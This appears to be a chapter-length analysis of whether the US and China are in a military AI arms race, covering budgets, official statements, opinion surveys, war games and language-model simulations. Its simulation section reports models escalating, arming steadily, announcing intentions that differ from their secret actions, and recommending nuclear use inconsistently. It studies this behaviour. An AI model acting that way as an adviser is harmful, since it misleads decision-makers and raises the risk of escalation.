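Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked in April 2026 to raise the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. This 240-fold increase overstates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings oversight of the department's uncrewed programmes together for the first time, so the group's budget includes work that other offices used to pay for. The total request for all autonomous and remotely operated systems is a fairer measure, and it rises about fourfold.

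Much of the increase depends on a separate bill. The Pentagon wants to get $350 billion of its budget through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget legislation, instead of the usual yearly appropriations (DefenseScoop, 2026). The table uses figures from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), and its last column subtracts the money that would come from the separate bill.

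| Item | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Fiscal 2027 without the separate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $1,009 billion (enacted) | $1,450 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion (requested) | $54.0 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Defence against uncrewed systems | $3.9 billion (enacted) | $20.6 billion | $6.2 billion |
| AI and joint command networks | No comparable figure | $58.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

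The two rows for uncrewed systems and defences against them add up to $74.6 billion, matching the "over $74B" in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Without the separate bill, the autonomy total would be only 10 per cent higher than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation. Even with the bill, the fourfold increase exaggerates yearly growth, because the Pentagon describes the extra money as a multi-year investment. If the Pentagon spread the additional $39.2 billion evenly over five years, autonomy would get about $22.6 billion a year, 69 per cent more than requested for fiscal 2026. That increase would still be far above Wallace's threshold for an arms race.

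The AI money is even more concentrated. Of the $58.5 billion, $46 billion would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres, which the Pentagon says it needs "to win the AI arms race". AI and command networks together would take 4 per cent of the whole budget with the separate bill and about 1 per cent without it. Scharre's objection that AI is a tiny share of American defence spending would be much weaker if Congress approved everything, but only a little weaker if it rejected the bill.

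The Pentagon is responding to China and to other threats. Its strategy puts defence of the American homeland first and deterrence of China second. The drone programme includes $14.4 billion for defences against uncrewed systems at more than 250 sites, and these defences would be useful against many enemies. GovCIO Media's *FY27 budget maps out plans for federal IT modernization* quotes a budget document that justifies the drone money by the spread of cheap uncrewed systems among "near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors". China is clearly one of the near-peer competitors, but the Pentagon would want some of these defences even if relations with Beijing were good.

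### Hegseth's race and Beijing's answer

The plainest American statement that a race is under way is a memo from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January as its new AI strategy. Hegseth wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. One of his seven priority projects, Swarm Forge, is a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another would use AI agents to help plan campaigns and carry out strikes.

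Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) take that phrase to mean AI that does not reliably do what people want. If they are right, Hegseth accepts the trade-off described in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams give up safety to stay ahead.

The unclassified part of the memo does not name China. Hegseth writes of adversaries in general and attributes the race to the fast pace of innovation in American companies. If that is the main cause, the Pentagon would keep adopting new models even without further Chinese progress. Bresnick sees a larger role for China. In The Star's *The AI race*, he says China's ability to manufacture military equipment quickly worries many people at the Pentagon and influences its programmes. He also thinks the PLA's progress has persuaded officials to bring commercial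 technology into the armed forces faster.

China's defence ministry replied to the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Jiang Bin objected on 11 March to using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance". He criticised reported American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, and insisted that people must control all weapons that use AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) reports his warning that the world of the film *The Terminator* could become real. China Daily (2026) reports that in January he had asked Washington to stop exaggerating a "China military threat".

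China's foreign ministry has a softer message, with spokeswoman Mao Ning saying that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told China Daily that integrating AI deeply into the American armed forces might trigger a global arms race, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. He considers today's language models too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons.

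Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, was more combative at a conference in Malaysia. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes him as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao suggested that China's control of rare earths, minerals required for many weapons, could limit what Washington does with its AI. Gao does not speak for the government, but his statement resembles Jiang Bin's objection to American dominance, and neither man promised that China would hold back.

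### China's new Five-Year Plan

The day after Jiang Bin's warning, China's parliament adopted a Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 that makes intelligentized warfare a military priority. Janes lists AI, uncrewed systems and autonomous systems among the plan's emphases. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, a subsection on advanced combat forces covers uncrewed and intelligent warfare, a first for a Five-Year Plan under Xi. Beijing is condemning an American military lead in AI while planning a large military AI effort of its own, which may reflect hypocrisy or a security dilemma.

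The timing does not suggest that China's plan was a direct reply to Hegseth. China set out the plan's strategic direction in October 2025, more than two months before his memo. The Pentagon had begun to expand its drone programmes well before China adopted the final text. Both governments were working on long-term plans at the same time, and neither could have rewritten a whole programme in the weeks between announcements.

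Analysts disagree about how far China's five-year plan is a response to the United States. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes an effort to insulate China from American export controls and treats technology as central to Beijing's rivalry with Washington. *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, from the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) in Washington, observes that the United States appears in the plan "only through its absence" and sees a consistent long-term approach. But ICAS also says that American export controls and investment barriers have entrenched China's push into AI. China may well have wanted advanced AI anyway and then made it a higher priority because of the controls, which would be a response to American economic pressure rather than to American drones.

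PLA thinkers are also less preoccupied with technology than the word "race" suggests. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* found that official and scholarly Chinese texts warn against treating technology as the main measure of modernization and say the PLA still needs people who are both technically competent and politically reliable. This concern suggests that the PLA's aims go beyond matching American software.

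### Is the race a story that suits its tellers?

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it helps them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American innovation could let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive has made similar arguments, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, called it an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done.

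These examples show a motive for exaggeration, but an argument can be true even if its supporters profit from it. Transformer's stronger evidence is about China. Beijing's main programme for spreading AI through the economy never mentions artificial general intelligence, and the new Five-Year Plan refers to it only cautiously. Nor has the government pooled the country's computing power for a single project. This is good evidence that China is not sprinting towards general intelligence, but it is weak evidence about the armed forces. An army can race to field drone swarms and targeting software while its government treats AI in general as a tool for economic growth.

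Arbel and Tokson object to the metaphor of a race. They point out that competition in military AI has no finish line, since each advance soon spreads and a new one follows. They are right that no one can win it as the United States won the race to the Moon. But the naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either, and scholars still call it an arms race because the two countries built ships quickly in response to each other. Under Wallace's definition, a competition without a finish line can still be an arms race, though it is harder to end.

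Those who see an arms race can now cite purchases as well as speeches. The analysts in The Star's report regard the 2,857 contract notices that McFaul and colleagues studied as proof that China's effort to draw civilian firms into military work is more than rhetoric. The Pentagon has asked for tens of billions of dollars. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that nobody is really confident the United States leads in military AI, and that people "see it as a highly contested race".

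The purchases show that both countries are serious about military AI, but not that they are buying it because of each other. The Chinese notices with published values came to about $268 million a year, while the US autonomy request for fiscal 2027 is roughly 200 times that. Secret Chinese programmes and different definitions could explain much of the gap. Still, the public evidence of an accelerating race comes mostly from the American side. We would also expect to see that evidence if American companies and officials were using China to get money.

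### Can a false belief start a race?

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This supposed "missile gap" helped to justify an American build-up. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own force later in the decade.

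Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of an AI race could work in the same way. If each side treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent, each new investment seems to confirm the fear. In the Richardson example, an error of about 78 per cent by one side was enough to start a runaway race. If Congress believed Wang's figure and the two countries were spending the same, its estimate would be 200 per cent too high. No public data can show whether Wang's figure was too high.

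Limited evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects the debate in China. Sacks was at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is a single anecdote about civilian policy, but Jiang Bin's reply in March shows that Beijing also pays attention to what the Pentagon says about AI.

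Fears of a rival's military AI become more accurate as governments act on them. Even if fears of Chinese military AI were exaggerated in 2019, they may be more accurate now, partly because the United States and China have spent the years since preparing for each other. Proving the original fears wrong would not remove the weapons, and it might not persuade either government to stop preparing.

### How the pair meets the four conditions

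American plans call for abnormally fast growth in spending, but sustained spending is not yet growing that fast. The Pentagon's total budget rose by 17 per cent before inflation in fiscal 2026, but almost all of the increase came from a one-off law, and its ordinary budget grew by about 1 per cent. The requested increase in autonomy funding for fiscal 2027 would clearly exceed Wallace's threshold if Congress passed the separate bill. China's total military spending grew by 7.4 per cent in 2025, which is below the threshold. The value of its published AI contracts grew by 12.5 per cent in the only period for which there is a comparison.

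The second condition is met, because the Third Offset, Replicator and the recent budgets were all partly responses to China. The third is met only in part. Chinese AI was a stated reason for the 2019 strategy and the commission's proposals, and one of Hegseth's projects is meant to keep American forces ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". But Replicator was a response to the size of China's forces, and Bresnick describes much of the Pentagon's current worry as being about China's manufacturing capacity.

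China responds to the United States, which makes the fourth condition easier to meet here than for Japan or Taiwan. PLA strategists studied the Third Offset, the PLA wants to find American submarines, and export controls have pushed Beijing towards self-reliance in AI. But no Chinese purchase can be traced to a particular American AI programme. The two countries are military rivals that react to each other, and AI is becoming a larger part of that rivalry. It would count as an AI arms race if Congress funded most of the 2027 request and the PLA then visibly accelerated its own programmes.

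### What this means for America's allies

The Pentagon wants its allies to take part in this rivalry. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, it calls for a new global standard of 5 per cent of GDP for allies' defence spending and expects them to take the lead against threats in their own regions. It also promises a strong defence along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and requests $1 billion to strengthen Taiwan's forces and another $1 billion to replace American equipment sent there. Japan spent 1.4 per cent of GDP on its armed forces in 2025, so it would have to spend more than three and a half times as much to reach 5 per cent. Such a large increase would look like an arms race in the data even if Japan made it mainly to satisfy the United States.

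American technology could influence allies as much as American demands do. The request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a network that passes targets between American forces. Japanese missile units will need software that can exchange data with the American systems if they are to receive those targets in a war. That would give Japan a reason to buy AI even if the PLA used none. This could partly explain Japan's plan to use foreign technology in its joint command.

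China may arm against an American ally's new weapons regardless of why the ally acquired them. A Japanese missile battery that uses American targeting software threatens Chinese ships whether Tokyo bought the software out of fear of China or to please Washington. The allies' motives could become clearer if American demands and Chinese behaviour moved in different directions. The Pentagon says President Trump wants a "stable and fair relationship with China" but still wants allies to spend 5 per cent. If relations improved and allied spending on AI kept rising, American pressure and technology would explain the increase better than fear of the PLA.

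## Survey experiments, war games and simulations

Experiments are the most direct test of the third condition, a response to Chinese AI in particular, because they can separate its effect from those of Chinese ships, American pressure and the war in Ukraine. Researchers give two groups the same question or crisis, vary only what each group is told about a rival's AI, and compare the answers.

### How Americans react to rivals' AI weapons

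The best-known survey experiment on attitudes to autonomous weapons is by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Earlier polls had asked Americans about these weapons without any context, and most people opposed them. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) varied the context. Support rose when respondents learned that the weapons would protect American troops, or that other nations were developing them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Colgate Maroon-News report on a later lecture. Horowitz said that moral qualms disappeared once people heard that adversaries already had such programmes.

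Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans and most military personnel opposed these weapons, criticised the experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter noted that Horowitz had asked some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. This is a fair worry, since assuming that a weapon works well removes one reason to oppose it. It matters less for the news about rivals, because a real government would tell the public the same thing when it wanted money.

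A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 found that 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). When the question included the premise that another country was working on them, support rose to 53 per cent, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent.

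Axios put China in its headline, but Gallup describes the question as about other nations in general. The result therefore doesn't show whether respondents feared a rival's weapons or wanted to copy them. Gallup also appears to have asked the same people both questions, so some may have changed their answer because they thought they were expected to. A randomised experiment avoids this by showing each version to a different group.

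People who support developing a weapon may not want it deployed. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults by ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, 49 per cent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21 per cent favoured deployment. Even if news of a rival's programme added 14 points, support for deployment would be 35 per cent, well short of a majority.

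Mentioning China does not always make Americans want to race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. But the question was about AI in general, and a voter may support both regulating chatbots and arming drones. News about China probably affects some people more than others. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans but 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

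*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* is an early study from GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University. It tested messages about a US–China AI arms race and found that warnings about its dangers have to explain the policy trade-offs. It also recommended studying how accurate information about Chinese AI affects opinion, because exaggeration could worsen tensions.

### Opinion in China, Taiwan and elsewhere

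Newer surveys cover more countries but vary other factors. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict Horowitz, because the enemy in this experiment was a target for the weapons, not a rival building them.

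Chinese respondents were the most supportive of the four groups. But in an older Ipsos poll that Amnesty International publicised, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents were opposed, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. Opinion may have shifted, or the two questions may have measured different things. Answers from China are also hard to interpret because people there may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

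*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, in January 2026. It asked about six uses of military AI, from non-lethal decision support to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The best predictor of support for military AI overall was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy.

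To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them regard military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary, which is how a person in a security dilemma would reason. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with greater support. These findings are correlations, and because the researchers did not vary the news respondents saw about a rival, the survey can't show whether such news changes support.

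A survey experiment with Japanese or Taiwanese respondents could test the 2019 warning directly. One group would read about new Chinese warships, and another about the same warships with AI that finds their targets. Both groups would then choose a defence budget or a list of weapons. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, the researchers would need about 3,100 people, roughly the size of Gallup's sample. Because the experiment would measure what voters accept, even a clear result would not show what a defence ministry would buy.

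### A RAND war game around Japan

War games can include the officials and officers whom public surveys mostly miss. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The players decided how much autonomy to give their own forces and used those decisions to signal resolve.

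Junichi Fukuda recounted the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo. China first announced that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack then cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central decision support system, but did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

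The escalation began when China, on instructions from its AI, sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the blockade, and it failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies replied by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, which caused the first deaths. China launched a full missile attack on the allied fleet and declared victory after the fleet withdrew with damage and casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

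RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account also points to two causes other than speed. The Americans could not understand a move that a machine had chosen, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed craft carried little risk.

In RAND's war game, Japan and the United States mostly let people make the decisions and put machines in danger, while China relied more on machines to decide but still had crews in the line of fire. RAND judged China's arrangement more dangerous because machine decisions leave people little time to intervene and deaths create pressure to retaliate. But the arrangement gave China the initiative, and the more cautious allies spent the game reacting.

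This was one game in which the players set their own levels of autonomy, so nobody can tell whether a war between human staffs and crewed ships would have gone differently. A one-ship blockade might have confused the Americans just as much if a Chinese admiral had thought of it. Every side also began the game fully armed, so it provides evidence about how AI might affect a crisis but very little about why governments buy AI.

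### Games that varied the AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a better-controlled design. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security acted as leaders of the fictional Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS used invented countries to reduce the influence of players' existing views of China. It randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that it told only one group how far Purple had adopted AI. Purple's moves followed a script that went from a tense dispute to conventional strikes on Green State's early-warning radars and satellites.

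In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups did not differ significantly, and over 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response. The players who did not know the capabilities of Purple's AI put more effort into diplomacy and thought the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI better. This fits the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which openness lowers the risk unless a tiny lead is enough to win the race.

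CSIS took the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 people is a small sample for that conclusion. With about 15 players in each group, a test could reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more in the share choosing any one option. Both groups also faced a rival that might have advanced AI, so the game can't show how they would have treated a rival without it. CSIS itself expects gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

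Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited a larger group, 214 experts in 48 teams, and named the countries. In their scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Each team advised the US president on when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or badly trained, but neither had a detectable effect. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate and others one that wanted to keep the status quo, and this did change their recommendations.

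The AI in that game was American, so the game can't show how people respond to Chinese AI. It does suggest that experts in a crisis care more about what China is doing than about the technical quality of a weapon. With 24 teams on each side of a comparison, though, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in how often teams chose an action, so they could have missed smaller effects.

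Other games address narrower questions. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) tested how autonomous and AI-aided vehicles would perform in small battles between American and Russian forces. In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a game about a crisis over Taiwan for political staff and China specialists in Washington. A participant who played a senior Chinese general wrote in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the game illustrated how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis spin out of control.

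War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, notes that war games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that their players are strongly biased towards action. A minister can put off a decision for a month, but a game may last only an afternoon, so its players have little reason to wait. Games therefore probably exaggerate how readily governments escalate.

### Language models that armed against each other

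Language models can play the same game hundreds of times at little cost, which solves the problem of few runs. But their choices are evidence about the models rather than about human decision-makers, and a model may repeat the strategic writing it learned from. The results matter here mainly because governments are starting to use such models for advice.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional states interacting for 14 days, with the same model running all eight. The study tested five models from 2023 in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times. The 27 available actions ranged from trade agreements and disarmament to nuclear attack.

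Military capacity rose steadily with every model in every situation, even when the game began without an attack, and even though disarming improved a state's political stability and standing abroad. Rivera and colleagues suspected from the models' written reasoning that the models equated more military spending with more security.

This is weaker evidence of a race than Rivera and colleagues implied when they called it an arms-race dynamic. All eight states were free to arm in every run, so there was no comparison with a state whose neighbours did not arm. Eight states that armed without regard to one another would have produced the same rising line, just as two independent budgets can look like a race in Richardson's equations. The states also had no AI programmes for their neighbours to react to.

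These older models may have chosen to arm more readily than people do. Lamparth and colleagues also ran their Taiwan Strait game with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. After the misfire, all three chose to increase domestic defence production more often than the human experts did. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, which are more capable models. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference, so a ministry could not have used these models to predict how a hawkish cabinet would differ from a cautious one.

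The final stage of a model's training strongly affects its behaviour. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack, but nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. An armed force that retrains a model for its own use could therefore change the model's behaviour in ways that tests of the public version would miss.

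### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models in charge of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of the games it played.

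| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, only through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. Threats rarely worked, and after one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

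Deadlines seemed to matter most for GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a regime about to fall, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenario. The briefings also encouraged boldness, and in at least one, a player read that the opportunity might not come again. War on the Rocks commented that such a finding is weak evidence of how nuclear crises between people would go and better evidence of how language models behave in games.

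Another study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, in many versions and five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models threatened nuclear force far more often, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

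The two results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. An average game contained about 31 decisions, so if players chose nuclear use at random in 2 per cent of their decisions, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's players had an opponent to beat and a history of earlier moves, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. A change of model can't explain the gap for GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies and chose nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games for Payne but under 2 per cent of its answers for Jensen and colleagues.

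Newer models thus still threaten readily, but how often they go further depends heavily on the design of the test. It is unknown whether they would also arm as steadily as the models of 2023, because neither study gave them a military budget. Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked whether states such as Japan and South Korea should seek nuclear weapons. The models advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time. Their answers differed much more on whether to cooperate with arms control agreements. GLM, a Chinese model, refused in 72 per cent of its answers and Google's Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE, another Chinese model, agreed in 59 per cent.

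A model's country of origin also poorly predicted its behaviour in a crisis. GLM and DeepSeek, both Chinese, chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often, but ERNIE, which is also Chinese, did so least often. The country a model advised made a bigger difference. Averaged over all eight models, the rate was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since models advising China often mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

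China, the United States and five other nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic concern is that a staff officer will ask a model for options, as the Pentagon and the PLA both seem to want. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give a different answer if asked again.

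## Whether leading in military AI gives a lasting advantage

Governments want AI in their headquarters despite such faults, partly because many leaders expect the country that leads in AI to win wars. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The same article notes that China's 2017 AI plan aimed to build a "first mover advantage", meaning a gain that goes to whoever fields a technology first and that followers cannot quickly cancel. Spelled out, the argument for racing goes as follows:

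1. AI will decide wars.
2. The country that leads in AI can turn its lead into fielded military power.
3. Followers cannot catch up quickly.
4. Falling behind is therefore unacceptable.

The conclusion depends on every step before it. If followers can catch up within months, for instance, a country that comes second loses little. A country may still need AI to avoid losing, even if nobody can keep a lead in it. That would justify steady investment, but not skipping tests to be first.

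### What AI is good for in war

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into gathering data, making a prediction, judging what matters, and acting. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is a frigate. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and they argue that this makes good data and human judgement more valuable, because both are needed alongside prediction. How much AI helps with a military task therefore depends on how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

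| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines do well: supply and administration | Automation is risky: it may hit the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

The PLA's work on AI for supply is among the easiest kinds of task for AI, while its search for submarines has a clear goal but sparse data. An enemy can also change what an AI program needs to recognise. If an American program became good at recognising Chinese landing ships, the PLA could put troops on car ferries, and the program would need new data in the middle of a war. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect wars fought with AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy, which do not suggest a quick victory.

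AI has improved enormously since the theory was published. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But this success fits the theory quite well, because there is a huge amount of code to learn from and programmers can check at once whether a program runs. Commanders have much less data about war and can't rerun a battle.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks, and the attacker can never test the whole plan beforehand. Even a country with a huge lead in AI and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence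 would limit what China and the United States could do to each other in a war over Taiwan, but it would not directly protect the island, which has no nuclear weapons.

AI could well decide a particular battle, especially one that depends on which side finds the other first, but the evidence that it will decide whole wars is much weaker.

### From a working model to a working force

According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for those ships. The American and Japanese navies, which were less committed to battleships, saw that the carrier could strike on its own. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master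 carrier warfare and failed.

By this theory, AI that helps people do their existing jobs should spread easily. Horowitz gives Project Maven as an example. Unlike swarms that replace crewed fighters, its software for sorting drone video does not threaten any powerful group of officers. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, and Horowitz attributes this partly to bureaucratic resistance.

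Money is a smaller problem for China than for almost any other country. Horowitz thought autocracies' distrust of their people would make them want to hand some decisions to algorithms, and the PLA's tenders for decision support fit that expectation. But the PLA would have to change its dual command by officers and political commissars before it could benefit fully from fast software.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, puts more weight on the economy behind the armed forces. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) is about how electricity changed war. Industry had its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, after factories had changed their layouts. Armed forces also took decades to extend electricity to searchlights, gun controls, radios and submarines. Russia pioneered electronic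 jamming in combat in 1904, but it could not use electricity as fully as Britain because its electrical industry was weak. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They disagree that commercial technology quickly narrows military gaps, which Horowitz had described as one possible outcome for AI. Downloading a language model does not give an army useful AI, just as owning a dynamo did not electrify an army.

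One view is that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that assessments of China's rise focus too much on its ability to innovate. In the *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (China Leadership Monitor), Ding compares China with Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the late twentieth century. Productivity in Japan's computer-making industries kept pace with America's, but productivity in its computer-using industries fell far behind. Ding expects China to have similar trouble spreading AI if the Communist Party directs the process from above. His evidence is mainly about economic growth over decades, though, and a navy can adopt an AI targeting program before AI has spread through the wider economy.

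The speed of adoption could matter more than a lead of a few months. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, the US armed forces take 18 months to put a new model to use, and the PLA takes ten. The PLA would then have the same capability in the field 17 months after the American model came out, one month before the US armed forces. Outsiders do not know the real figures, though the PLA's slowness in adopting lessons from Ukraine suggests that it may need longer than ten months. Hegseth's 30-day order does not ensure that American units will use new models well.

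### Copying fighters and copying software

Political scientists have often assumed that a rising power can catch up cheaply by copying. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become too complex for this. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), they explain that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, which means engineers learn it from experience and never write it down. Stolen blueprints do not contain it, and hiring or kidnapping one engineer would supply only a small part. An impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly misplaced cooling hole can ruin an engine. By 2019, China had worked on one class of fighter engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its best ones still blew up in ground tests.

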